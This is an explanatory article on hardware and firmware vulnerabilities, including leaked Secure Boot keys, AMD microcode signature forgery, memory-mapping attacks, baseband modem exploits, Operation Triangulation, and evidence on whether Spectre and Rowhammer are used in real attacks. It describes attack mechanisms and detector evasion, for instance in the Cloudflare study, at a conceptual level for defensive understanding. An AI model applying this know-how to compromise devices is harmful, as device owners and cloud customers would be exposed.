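The holder of Secure Boot's platform key decides who may change the lists of approved and forbidden programs. AMI supplied motherboard makers with sample platform keys for testing, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and expected the makers to replace them with their own, but many did not. In July 2024, Binarly reported that hundreds of models from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte and Supermicro had shipped with these keys, and that the private half of one had leaked online. Binarly named the problem PKfail.

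An attacker with administrator rights and the leaked key can add their own bootloader to the approved list, and Secure Boot will then start it, as designed. AMI cannot make the leaked key secret again, so every affected machine needs a new platform key, installed either by a firmware update or by an owner who knows how to do it by hand.

The same difficulty arises when a signed bootloader has a bug. The vendor can release a corrected version, but the old one still has a valid signature, so an attacker can copy it onto a fully updated machine and Secure Boot will accept it. Blocking this attack requires adding the old version to each machine's forbidden list.

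Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in the Windows bootloader in January 2022 but did not immediately revoke the old versions, and the BlackLotus malware later used one of them. Microsoft began revoking them in stages in 2023 and left the first steps to administrators. Revocation can stop a machine from starting from old installation discs, recovery drives and backups. A machine won't start at all if the bootloader it still uses is revoked.

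The list is also limited in size, typically to about 32 KB. In 2020, the entries added in response to BootHole, a flaw in the bootloader that most Linux systems use, took up roughly a third of that space. Linux developers have since added version numbers to their bootloaders, so that one short entry can block every release before a certain number. This works only for bootloaders that carry the numbers, and each machine still has to receive the entry.

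### EntrySign: forged microcode

Processors also check signatures on microcode updates. In 2025, researchers at Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw that let them write microcode that AMD's Zen processors accepted as genuine. In one demonstration, they made the processor's random number generator always return 4.

A signature covers only the hash of an update, so nobody should be able to construct a second update with the same hash. AMD mistakenly computed the hash with AES-CMAC, which is designed to let two parties who share a secret key confirm that nobody altered a message. It combines the message with the key to produce a short tag, and it is safe only if attackers don't know the key.

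AES-CMAC divides a message into 16-byte blocks. It combines the first block with the key to produce an intermediate value, mixes that value into the second block, and so on until the last result becomes the tag. Nobody can predict how a change to the message will affect the tag without the key, but an attacker who has the key can run each step backwards. The attacker can then choose nearly all of a message freely and calculate the one block that produces the desired tag. A proper hash function has no secret key, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards.

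From Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, the key AMD used to check updates was an example printed in a publication by NIST, the American standards agency, so attackers didn't need to extract it from a chip. In the Openwall mailing list discussion *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a contributor suggests that AMD didn't realise the key had to be secret and so picked a well-tested value. That is plausible, since someone who understood the need for secrecy would probably not have chosen AES-CMAC. A secret key would only have delayed the attack until someone recovered it from a chip, because every processor needs the key to check an update.

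According to TechSpot's *Google researchers uncover critical security flaw AMD Zen*, an attacker needs local administrator rights. Forged microcode, like any other microcode update, lasts only until the power goes off. The danger is greatest for cloud customers whose provider promises that even its own administrators can't read their data.

AMD was able to repair the flaw because the code that checks updates can itself be partly changed. The fix must be applied early in startup, before an attacker can load anything. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that operating system updates alone can't fully resolve the problem. Owners need a new BIOS from the machine's maker. This limits what a Linux administrator can do, even though Linux normally delivers AMD's microcode.

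### Domas's attack beneath the memory protections

In August 2026, Christopher Domas published a way to reach protected memory on older AMD processors by changing how physical addresses map to locations in the memory chips. After the processor translates a virtual address into a physical one, the memory controller converts the physical address into a bank, row and column in those chips. The protections for SMM and the security processor work on physical addresses, before this conversion.

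Domas (2026) found in *skitter-creek-bath-salts* that the kernel can change how addresses map to memory cells while the machine is running. An address that the kernel is allowed to use then leads to cells that hold protected data. The hardware checks the address against its list of forbidden ranges, finds no match and allows the access. The kernel then restores the original mapping.

This is difficult because the change makes everything in memory appear to move at once, including the program making the change. Domas kept the machine running by switching very briefly while the processor worked from its caches. He also had to work out the new arrangement, which AMD's manuals describe only partly. Each bit of the final location is a fixed combination of certain bits of the address. He observed where known values reappeared, which gave him enough equations for a standard solver to recover the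 whole rule.

Domas read code from SMM and from the security processor, including part of the routine it uses for signatures. He also read the saved state of sleeping processor cores, which includes a copy of each core's microcode update. The core reloads this copy when it wakes. Domas says the same method can write to the copy, but he doesn't demonstrate altered microcode running. If that worked, it would bypass the signature check, because the processor checks an update when the update first loads.

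The attack requires control of the kernel. InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) first says that unprivileged software can carry it out, but later states the requirement correctly. Domas tested it only on AMD's Family 16h. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) covers Families 15h and 16h, whose main designs date from 2011 to 2015, and says the settings involved "may not be lockable". AMD no longer provides security updates for these processors. If the settings have no lock, continued support would probably have made little difference, because a BIOS can only turn on a lock that the hardware provides.

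Domas chose Family 16h because it was the last generation whose manuals document these settings. He argues that every modern memory controller performs a similar conversion, so the idea may extend to newer processors. That is a good reason to test them, but their controllers may lock the settings, and he hasn't shown the attack on a newer processor.

Researchers have found related weaknesses in current AMD servers, whose chips use a network called Infinity Fabric to carry data between cores, memory and devices. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that the motherboard's firmware configures part of this network because only the motherboard's maker knows which components are present. A malicious cloud operator could change this configuration to redirect the security processor's memory accesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*,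 the researchers could then decrypt a customer's protected virtual machine and forge the report meant to show that the machine is genuine.

They confirmed this on Zen 5 servers, and AMD issued firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. *STALEUS* (2026) reaches a similar result through a different part of the chip, by changing settings so that the security processor no longer has an up-to-date view of main memory. Like Domas's attack, both change something the protection depends on, rather than the protection itself.

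### When a signature in ROM grows weak

A boot ROM can become insecure even if it contains no mistakes. The public key and the method of checking signatures are often fixed when the chip is made. If researchers then find a way to forge such signatures with less computation, the maker can't switch existing chips to a stronger method. A forger could sign malicious firmware that every device with that key would accept, and the maker could revoke the key only if the designers had included a spare.

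RSA is one of the most common signature methods. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the private key. In many older systems, the product was 1,024 bits long. NIST no longer allows new signatures with such keys, but it still permits checking old ones, as an old boot ROM does whenever it starts.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on 1024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

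In the first, two AI agents repeated an attack from that September that forges a signature without finding the private key. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents cut the computation from 1,380 years on one processor core to 391, mainly through better code. They finished in under four days by using up to 300,000 cores.

The attacker must first get the signer to process about four billion chosen numbers, which would take 46 days at 1,000 a second. A device that only checks signatures can't do this because it doesn't have the private key. The attacker would need access to the maker's signing service, which DeepMind's test imitated in software. The attack doesn't work as described if the service computes the hash itself. However, the attacker collects the results before choosing what to forge, so a temporary break-in could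 in principle let them sign malicious firmware later.

Firmware signatures often cover a 32-byte hash. In a common signature format, the researchers' method works most easily when the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes being signed, far more than the hash occupies. For hashes this short, DeepMind estimates that a new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous algorithm, but nobody has run it on keys of a realistic size.

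The second result is about factoring, which needs only the public key and so applies more directly to a boot ROM. Antipov estimates that factoring the key in the experiment would take 500,000 to a million core-years. DeepMind proposes doing some of the work once and reusing it, so that each further key would take about one-thirtieth of the computation. On 300,000 cores, if the work divided perfectly among them, the first key would take about two to three years and each later one roughly three to six weeks. Nobody has implemented the method, and real factoring includes a step that is hard to divide among many machines.

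Factoring records are also rising. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number, in September 2026, 16 days after the previous record. A 1024-bit key is considerably harder to factor.

DeepMind's researchers report no attack on a working system and no forged firmware for a device with a 1024-bit key in ROM. The proposed saving in computation would matter most to someone attacking many keys. A maker often uses one key for an entire product line, so an attacker targeting that line has to factor only one, and the shared preparation alone takes about as much computation as factoring a single key.

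## Baseband and other chips that run their own software

A phone has several processors besides the one that runs its apps. One of them, the baseband processor (or modem), handles everything the phone exchanges with the mobile network, including calls, texts and internet data. It runs its own operating system and firmware alongside the main processor, as a management engine does in a PC.

Attacking a modem may require only a transmitter within radio range or, in the worst cases, the victim's phone number, whereas Spectre and Rowhammer attackers must already be running a program on the machine. Most modem flaws are ordinary programming mistakes in firmware, so the maker can usually correct them. They stay open mainly because the fixes reach phones, cars and other devices late or not at all.

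### Why modems are hard to secure

Messages on a mobile network have many fields, often of variable length, and the modem must find where each one begins and ends. If the firmware sets aside 100 bytes for a field and copies in 200 without checking the length, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes well can make the modem run their code. Google disclosed a similar flaw in its Pixel phones in June 2026. According to the GCVE (2026) entry for CVE-2026-0164, a missing bounds check in the modem could let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user.

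Most modem firmware is in C and C++, which leave such checks to the programmer. Engineers call these languages memory-unsafe.

Google (2024) explains that an attacker can set up a false base station and send manipulated data to nearby phones. Many calls now go through IMS, a system that carries voice as internet data, and an attacker may be able to reach the part of the modem that handles it from anywhere in the world. A phone also has to read some messages before it can check who sent them.

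Modem code is often old as well. Black Hat's *Over the Air Under the Radar* (2023), a talk on attacking the Pixel 6's modem, lists "many legacy protocols with outdated security practice" among the modem's problems. TechSpot describes the code as tens of megabytes of largely proprietary software, which outsiders can usually study only by reverse engineering it. Most basebands lack protections that are standard in Android, and Google says tight performance limits make those protections hard to add.

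Exploit marketplaces often pay relatively little for baseband attacks, which Google takes as a sign that the flaws may be plentiful. Buyers might also pay less because controlling the modem doesn't by itself give them control of the phone.

### The Samsung Exynos flaws of 2023

In late 2022 and early 2023, Google's Project Zero reported 18 flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems. Four of them let an attacker who knew only the victim's phone number run code on the modem over the internet, without the victim answering a call or opening anything. Willis (2023) said that tests had confirmed this and that skilled attackers could quickly build a silent, working attack. The other 14 flaws were less serious because they required a malicious network operator or local access to the phone.

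The affected devices probably included Samsung's Galaxy S22 and many of its cheaper phones, several Vivo models, Google's Pixel 6 and 7, and any vehicle with the Exynos Auto T5123 chip. The Record reported that Samsung had not yet patched the flaws for consumers when Project Zero disclosed them in mid-March 2023. Google's March update fixed all four serious flaws on Pixels, although its bulletin at first listed only one. Within a week of the disclosure, Willis noted that patches had become more widely available.

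Pixel owners therefore waited a few months at most after the first reports. Willis expected the wait to vary by manufacturer. Project Zero normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and four of the less serious flaws had already passed that deadline. It made an exception for the four serious flaws, withholding their details because it thought publication would help attackers far more than defenders.

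Until a fix arrived, owners could turn off Wi-Fi calling and Voice-over-LTE, which kept attackers from reaching the modem over the internet. But some mobile operators control these settings, so not everyone could turn them off.

### From the modem to the main processor

An attacker who controls the modem can already intercept ordinary calls and texts, including login codes, because they pass through it. Most apps encrypt their traffic before it reaches the modem. To read messages in those apps, or files on the phone, the attacker must also break into the main processor.

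The modem and the main processor often share memory chips. If an IOMMU or similar unit is well configured, the modem can only write to an area that both processors use, and software on the main processor then reads the data from there. On the Pixel 6, the data passes through a kernel interface to the modem drivers and the phone's radio services. An attacker can look for a mistake in the memory restrictions or a bug in any of this software. An IOMMU doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting software bugs, as GPUBreach showed on graphics processors.

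In August 2026, researchers at SSD Secure Disclosure demonstrated both steps on a Realme C33, a phone with a Unisoc T612 chip. According to SC Media's *New Unisoc modem flaw allows Android kernel access* (2026), they first used a known flaw to put their code on the modem, then made a video call to the phone. If the victim answered, the code exploited a weakness in how the modem's firmware isolated memory and gained control of the Android kernel. Mascellino's *UNISOC Modem Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via Video Calls* (2026) also reports kernel-level access. Motorola, Samsung and Nokia use Unisoc chips in some of their phones, but the researchers showed the full attack on one model with particular Android patch levels. The attack is also less dangerous than the four Exynos flaws because someone has to answer the call.

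In September 2026, Google confirmed that attackers had also used a modem flaw against a "limited" number of Pixel phones (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Pixel phones were exploited in 'targeted' attack related to modem*). *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-58704, as a logic error that lets a nearby attacker bypass a permission check without any action by the user. According to a Chinese news report, *谷歌Pixel手机曝0-Day漏洞* (华商网, 2026), it let attackers break out of the modem's sandbox and reach other data on the phone. If so, they may have needed another flaw to get into the modem first. Google fixed the flaw in that month's update but did not name the attackers or their victims.

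### Hardening the Pixel modem

Google has added several protections to its modem firmware, and it calls the Pixel 9 its most hardened baseband up to that point. Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 9 supports new security features to mitigate baseband attacks* lists three of them:

- Stack canaries are known values placed in memory next to the data that controls where a function returns. An overflow that reaches this data usually changes the canary first, and the firmware can then stop.
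- Control flow integrity restricts the firmware to approved paths through its code.
- Automatic initialisation fills certain memory with zeros before use, so the firmware can't act on leftover values.

All three are mitigations, so the faulty code is still there.

Rust, a memory-safe language, can prevent many of these mistakes. The Pixel 10 is the first Pixel with Rust code in its modem. Google used Rust for the part that reads replies from DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, because modern networks use DNS even for basic operations such as call forwarding. An earlier Pixel modem had a memory flaw in the same part. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* reports that the new code takes up 371 KB, almost all of it from an existing open-source library and the packages it depends on.

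The work shows why such changes are slow. At first, the Rust code accidentally replaced the modem's fast memory-copying routines, which reduced performance and increased power use until the engineers removed the duplicates. Google also says 371 KB may be too much for smaller devices. On the Pixel, that is at most a few per cent of the firmware, and Google accepts that serious flaws may remain in the rest. The Rust code also passes its results to older C functions.

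New flaws are still turning up. The December 2025 bulletin (Android Open Source Project, 2025) includes a high-severity flaw that could disrupt the modem, and the June 2026 bulletin (Android Open Source Project, 2026) lists at least three critical modem flaws that could let an attacker run code remotely. These bulletins are poor evidence about the hardening because they also cover older Pixels, and a protection may make a listed flaw unusable on newer ones. The flaw used in the September attacks is better evidence, because a memory-safe language does not stop a program from granting a permission it should refuse.

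### Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and graphics chips

Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips also run their own firmware and process messages from strangers' devices. Their range is much shorter than a mobile network's, so an attacker usually has to be in the same building or just outside it. After taking over the chip, the attacker again has to bypass the memory restrictions or exploit a driver.

Because graphics processors have no radio, an attacker normally reaches one through an app or web page that sends it work. The precondition for an attack is therefore closer to Spectre's.

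Android's monthly updates include fixes for many of these parts. The second part of the September 2026 update fixed 85 flaws in the kernel and in components from companies including Arm, Imagination Technologies, MediaTek, Unisoc and Qualcomm (SecurityWeek, 2026). Adam Boynton of the device-management company Jamf was most concerned about a Wi-Fi-related memory flaw, though it may be in Android's own software rather than in a Wi-Fi chip.

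### Operation Triangulation

In Operation Triangulation, spies used a hidden feature of Apple's chips to take over iPhones. The security company Kaspersky discovered the campaign when it noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its own office network. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) published the full attack sequence, which used four previously unknown flaws and worked on iOS versions up to 16.2.

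The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious PDF, which the phone processed without showing the owner anything. A bug in Apple's font-handling code, which dated from the early 1990s, let the PDF run the attackers' program. That program used a kernel flaw, CVE-2023-32434, to read and write all of the phone's physical memory.

On an older phone, this would have been enough. Newer iPhones have a hardware-based defence, the Page Protection Layer, that protects the page tables and other sensitive data even from an attacker who can write to kernel memory. The attackers bypassed it with CVE-2023-38606.

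Software controls a chip's components and exchanges data with them through hardware registers, which have physical addresses just as memory does. The iPhone's firmware lists each component's addresses, but most of the ones the attackers used were not listed. Larin found no reference to them in Apple's firmware or published source code. When the attackers' program wrote some data, a destination and a short check value to these registers, the hardware put the data at that destination without applying the usual protection. The program used this mainly to change page tables. The technique worked on Apple's A12 to A16 chips, introduced between 2018 and 2022.

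Larin traced the unknown registers to a small processor that helps run the graphics unit. Their addresses were close to that processor's known addresses, and the attack began by adjusting the graphics unit's power controls. When he tried to access the registers himself, the graphics processor crashed almost immediately.

In January 2024, the hardware researcher Hector Martin recognised the check value, which had looked like a secret code, as an error-correcting code. Larin and colleagues concluded that the feature writes directly to a cache and was probably meant for debugging. This would also explain why Larin's attempts to overwrite kernel code through it worked only once.

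How the attackers learned about the feature is still unknown. They could have found the values behind the error-correcting code by trial and error, but they would have needed to know that the feature existed, which registers controlled it and in what order to use them. Apple may have revealed some of this by mistake in an earlier release. Given the discovery about the error-correcting code, the feature is more likely to be left over from testing than a deliberate back door, but neither can be ruled out.

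Apple couldn't remove the registers from phones it had sold, so it blocked software from reaching them. The kernel checks a list of address ranges before it lets software map certain physical addresses, and Apple added the ranges used in the attack to that list. An attacker who got past the new check could presumably use the registers again, but might no longer need them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) dates the fix to iOS 15.7.8 and 16.6. It describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that passed in 2025 from a surveillance company's customer to a suspected Russian espionage group and then to criminals in China. Securelist's *Coruna* compared the code and established that one of these exploits is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The kit doesn't work on the latest iOS, but it endangers phones without the updates. It also contains four other ways around the Page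 Protection Layer, so the attackers had options besides the hidden registers.

### Which flaws are fixed in silicon?

Apple writes the operating system for its own phones, which made the Triangulation fix relatively easy to deliver. The chip's maker usually writes the fix for a modem, and the phone or car maker then has to include it in an update. Those updates end when the manufacturer stops supporting the device.

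| Flaw | Where the cause is | What can change in devices already sold |
|---|---|---|
| The Exynos flaws (2023) | Modem firmware | The device maker can replace the faulty code |
| Unisoc T612 memory isolation (2026) | Modem firmware | The device maker can replace the code if Unisoc supplies a fix |
| SIM commands, CVE-2026-57550 | A documented SIM feature that some modems support | The maker can turn the feature off |
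| Apple's hidden registers, CVE-2023-38606 | Circuits in the chip | iOS can block access, but the registers remain |
| Qualcomm MDM9207 (2026) | Boot ROM | The original code stays, though some ROMs allow patches |

The SIM flaw comes from RUN AT, a standard feature that lets a SIM card send commands to the modem. SC Media's *Malicious SIM cards can take over cellular-connected devices* (2026) reports that researchers from the University of Birmingham and the company Fuzzware found 9 of 26 tested devices susceptible, including modules from Quectel and phones from OPPO and ASUS. An attacker has to insert a hostile SIM or compromise the one already there. This is unlikely to happen to a phone in someone's pocket, but it is easier to do to an unattended electric-car charger or industrial router. Attackers could permanently disable a phone's mobile connection or, in some cases, take over the whole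 device. Qualcomm offers a safer configuration, but device makers have to adopt it. Neither Qualcomm nor Quectel had issued a public advisory by August 2026.

The Qualcomm boot ROM flaw is the hardest of these to repair. *Critical bug in Qualcomm modems* (Laskov, 2026) describes how Alexander Kozlov and Sergey Anufrienko took full control of an MDM9207, which belongs to a family of chips common in phones, cars, trucks and other connected equipment. Their talk was about Sahara, the protocol Qualcomm's boot ROMs use to accept software over a cable, so the attack probably requires physical access, as checkm8 does on iPhones. A modem in a truck or a roadside cabinet is often easier to reach unobserved than a phone, and its owner may use it for much longer.

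## How often hardware flaws are used in real attacks

No public report confirms that a criminal or a spy has used Spectre, Meltdown or Rowhammer against a real victim. Attackers have used firmware flaws several times, and have also used flaws in phone chips, as in Operation Triangulation. Part of the difference may be that firmware attacks leave more evidence. Malicious firmware stays on a chip, where an investigator can find it. A Spectre attack only reads memory, so it normally leaves no altered file or log entry.

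### Spectre and related leaks

Shortly after the disclosures of January 2018, security companies noticed a surge of Meltdown and Spectre samples on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. According to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*, the samples were harmless variations on the researchers' demonstration code. Virus Bulletin's *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre* (2018) doubted that much malware would ever use the flaws, because reading memory doesn't let an attacker run programs or open stored files. It pointed to Heartbleed, a software flaw that also exposed large amounts of memory and that attackers had apparently used little. However, in April 2014 someone used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

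In March 2021, the researcher Julien Voisin described two working Spectre exploits that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal. They seem to come from Canvas, a commercial toolkit that companies use to test their own defences, and Binary Defense warned that adversaries probably had them too. SecurityWeek reported that experts disagreed about the danger. Many machines probably still lacked the patches, but no known attacks followed.

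CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has evidence attackers are using. In November, The Hacker News checked it for three newly announced data-leaking flaws in AMD's latest server chips and found none of them (*Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, 2026). Neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because AMD had earlier said that these chips were not vulnerable to two of the three flaws, so for about a year defenders had no reason to look for such attacks.

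Detecting these attacks is also difficult. Processors can count events such as wrong branch predictions, and an unusual number may indicate an attack. But ordinary programs cause wrong predictions all the time, and few computer owners monitor the counts. Cloudflare monitored them, but its detector missed an attack by the company's own researchers.

### Rowhammer

*Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020), a study of the risk to cloud companies, found no evidence that anyone had used Rowhammer in practice. Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues still knew of no case outside academia when they published *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025). They reviewed 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks and found that many tested few memory modules, overestimated what an attacker could do or assumed unrealistic situations.

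Some of the same researchers then tested how well the published attack tools work on ordinary computers. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a program, often on a USB stick, that automatically tried to work out which addresses belong to neighbouring rows and then ran up to seven hammering tools. The volunteers returned 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

| Group | Sets of results | Share with flipped bits |
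|---|---|---|
| All | 1,006 | 12.5% |
| Intel processors | 777 | 15.8% |
| AMD processors | 224 | 1.3% |
| DDR3 memory | 302 | 27.2% |
| DDR4 memory | 502 | 8.8% |
| DDR5 memory | 83 | 0% |

The first step was the main obstacle, succeeding in only 45% of cases. The figures for AMD and DDR5 are probably low because the program did not include ZenHammer or Phoenix, which was not yet public. Longer tests also found more bit flips. The real share of vulnerable machines is therefore likely higher than 12.5%.

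Criminals could probably take over a smaller share of machines with these tools. The program flipped bits but did not use the flips to gain control of anything, and several of its tools needed a memory setting that an ordinary user usually can't turn on. Heckel and colleagues consider 12.5% enough to interest attackers, but say that turning their program into a real attack would take serious engineering. A one-in-eight chance is more useful to someone infecting computers at random, who can ignore the failures, than to someone after a particular server.

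Rowhammer should be easier to detect than Spectre because it changes data. A failed attempt may crash a program, and a server with ECC can record the errors it corrects. But memory also fails for ordinary reasons, and an administrator who sees such errors will probably replace the module without suspecting an attack. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) argues that prevention often lags behind new attacks, and proposes that machines report evidence of Rowhammer to another computer, which decides whether to keep trusting them.

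### Firmware implants and bootkits

The three pieces of malware below exploit the firmware and startup weaknesses described earlier. The security company ESET reported LoJax in 2018 and attributed it to Sednit, a group that the American government links to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used a driver from a legitimate hardware tool to copy the firmware from the motherboard's flash chip, add their own module and write the modified firmware back. The module reinstalled their software in Windows at every startup, even after the owner replaced the disk.

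MoonBounce, which Kaspersky reported in January 2022, also hid in the flash chip, but it altered an existing part of the firmware and left no trace on the disk. Kaspersky attributed it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group. Kaspersky found the implant on a single machine, using a scanner that inspects firmware. Most security software at the time did not inspect firmware, so there may well have been other victims.

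BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that runs before the operating system. It stays on the disk and uses one of the old, unrevoked Windows bootloaders to get past Secure Boot. Its seller advertised it on criminal forums for $5,000, so attackers could buy it instead of having to understand firmware themselves.

| Malware or flaw | Where the attacker gains control | What the attacker needed first |
|---|---|---|
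| LoJax | The motherboard's flash chip | Administrator rights, and firmware that failed to protect the chip from changes |
| MoonBounce | The motherboard's flash chip | Unknown, though Kaspersky assumed remote access to the machine |
| BlackLotus | The startup files on the disk | Administrator rights, and a machine that still accepted the old bootloader |
| CVE-2024-54085 | A server's BMC | A network connection to the BMC |

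Attackers used LoJax and BlackLotus on machines where they already controlled Windows, either to keep that control or to disable Windows' defences.

The BMC flaw CVE-2024-54085 is different because it can give an attacker initial access. The attacker only has to make a request look as though it comes from the server itself. CISA (2025) added the flaw to the catalogue on 25 June, along with flaws in a D-Link router and Fortinet's security software. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Attacks on BMCs were already known, since the implant found in 2021 had wiped the disks of HPE servers.

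CISA named no attackers or victims, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* lists the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, warns that an intruder could install malware beneath the operating system, restart servers endlessly or damage them with excessive voltage. The access would allow all of this, but Eclypsium doesn't report that anyone has done it.

EPSS, a statistical model, estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for the BMC flaw was about 61%. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025) lists 0.3% for Phoenix, along with an assessment by CISA that only demonstration code existed. CISA recorded that assessment 22 minutes after the entry appeared, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did later. EPSS is also trained on detected attacks, so it is a poor guide to attacks that are hard to detect.

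### The Cloudflare Workers study

Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' JavaScript on servers around the world, still uses shared processes, an arrangement Google gave up in Chrome. One process may hold thousands of customers' scripts. Cloudflare freezes each script's clock during calculations and forbids threads and shared memory.

In *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues got around the frozen clock by requesting the time from an outside server before and after each measurement. Their attack leaked 120 bits per hour. They didn't consider this an immediate threat, but noted that slow demonstrations often need only more engineering to become practical. They also built a detector that moves scripts showing signs of Spectre into separate processes. It wrongly flagged 0.61% of scripts, and Cloudflare put it into service.

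Researchers from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh tried again in 2024 and early 2025, this time on the live service with its defences on. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) reports the results.

An outside clock can be wrong by a millisecond or more, while a cached read and an uncached one differ by nanoseconds. The 2021 attack made up for this by repeating the leak 250,000 times for every bit. The new attack exploits the rule a cache uses to discard data, so that one access that depends on the secret leads to a long series of either fast or slow reads. Interruptions spoil the effect after about 0.4 milliseconds, so the attack repeats the process many times and adds up the differences. In 253 test sessions over 28 hours, the two cases were always distinguishable, typically by 1.17 milliseconds. Even a clock on a server in Stockholm, about 1,200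 km away, was accurate enough. The best clock ran on the same machine as the attack, inside another Cloudflare product.

The attacker's script also had to share a process with the victim's, which was easy to arrange because Cloudflare usually starts a script on the machine where another script requests it. The researchers planted a login token, a string that a website accepts as proof of identity, in a second script they owned. The attacking script found its own place in memory, followed internal pointers to the other script's data and read the token bit by bit.

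The attack leaked 12 bits per second, 360 times the 2021 rate, with an average accuracy of 99.16%. The researchers measured this by reading 128 bytes of known system data, and report that the token leaked at a similar rate and accuracy. To get the best results, they worked at night on one chosen machine whose processors were only 10% to 25% busy. The attack succeeded less often when the machine was busier. However, an attacker could choose a data centre where it is night, and Cloudflare's servers are so similar that an attack tuned on one should work on others.

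The detector missed the attack for two reasons. First, it moved a suspicious script only after the script had finished, and the researchers could keep theirs running for 5 to more than 20 hours by sending it regular messages. Second, it relied on the ratio of wrong branch predictions to a measure of how much different code the script was running. The constant messages to the clock caused a lot of extra code to run, which made the ratio look normal. Schwarzl and colleagues call both weaknesses fundamental, but the first seems fixable, since a detector can check scripts while they run. The second is harder to fix because an attacker can always add harmless activity to change a ratio.

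Cloudflare has since added three defences, which Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, describe:

- The V8 sandbox replaces full memory addresses with offsets that reach only a limited region. This stops the researchers' gadget, though others may still work.
- Since September 2025, memory protection keys have made the processor block a script that tries to read memory carrying another script's key. Only about 12 keys are available, so random assignment would stop 11 of every 12 such reads. Cloudflare also arranges the keys so that no two scripts close together in memory share one.
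- The detector now takes account of scripts that run for a long time or send many messages.

Cloudflare found no signs that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years. This is some evidence that no one had, because a script that exchanges timing messages for hours is unusual, and the researchers say the timings contain recognisable patterns. But Schwarzl and Pedersen don't explain what signs Cloudflare looked for, and Cloudflare's detector would have missed a similar attack for most of that period.

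### What can an attacker read at these rates?

The time an attack takes is the amount of data divided by the leak rate. At 12 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 21 seconds to leak, and a gigabyte (8 billion bits) takes about 21 years. The fastest rate below is the rounded figure from *Intel's Memory Leak Nightmare* (Meierhans, 2025) for the 2025 attack on Intel's separated predictions.

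| Attack | Rate | A 256-bit key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers, 2021 | 120 bits per hour | 2 hours 8 minutes | About 7,600 years |
| Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 21 years |
| TONTOU on AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | 6 seconds | 5.8 years |
| Branch Privilege Injection on Intel | 5,000 bytes per second | 6 milliseconds | 2.3 days |

These times don't account for errors or for preparation, such as finding the key, which often takes longer than reading it. If each bit is read correctly 99.16% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly is 0.9916²⁵⁶, or about 12%. Reading the key three times and taking the majority value for each bit raises this to about 95% and still takes only 64 seconds.

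The Cloudflare detector's designers assumed that no attack could leak anything useful within 30 seconds. That was true in 2021, when an attack would have leaked one bit in that time. At 12 bits per second, an attacker gets 360 bits in 30 seconds, more than a whole key. Over 20 hours, the same attack could read about 108 kilobytes, which is enough for many passwords and tokens but not for a customer database. However, a stolen token could let the attacker log in and download the database at normal speed.

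### Why is the record so thin?

One explanation is that Spectre and Rowhammer are impractical outside a laboratory. The attacker usually has to run code on the right machine, adapt the attack to its processor or memory, and cope with noise from other programs. The Canvas exploits support this view, because working Spectre code became available while many machines were still unpatched and no widespread attacks followed.

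The other explanation is that attackers have had easier methods. Someone who can steal a password or buy a browser exploit has little reason to spend months on a side channel. If so, attackers would use hardware flaws more often if those methods stopped working or if the necessary expertise became easier to acquire. This explanation also fits the quiet period after the Canvas leak, when the easier methods still worked. Operation Triangulation supports it more directly. Its attackers used a hidden hardware feature on newer iPhones because Apple's extra protection blocked the ordinary method.

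The Cloudflare study weakens the claim that these attacks are impractical, at least on shared servers. Over five years, better techniques turned a slow demonstration into one that could steal a key in under a minute. But an outsider would have found the work harder, because the researchers were experts, and some of them worked for Cloudflare and had internal tools for checking their results.

Ordinary criminals probably rarely use hardware flaws both because the attacks are impractical and because easier methods exist, and it is hard to tell how much each reason matters. For well-funded attackers with a particular target, the existence of easier methods seems to be the stronger reason, since they have already used difficult firmware and hardware techniques to get things they couldn't easily get otherwise.

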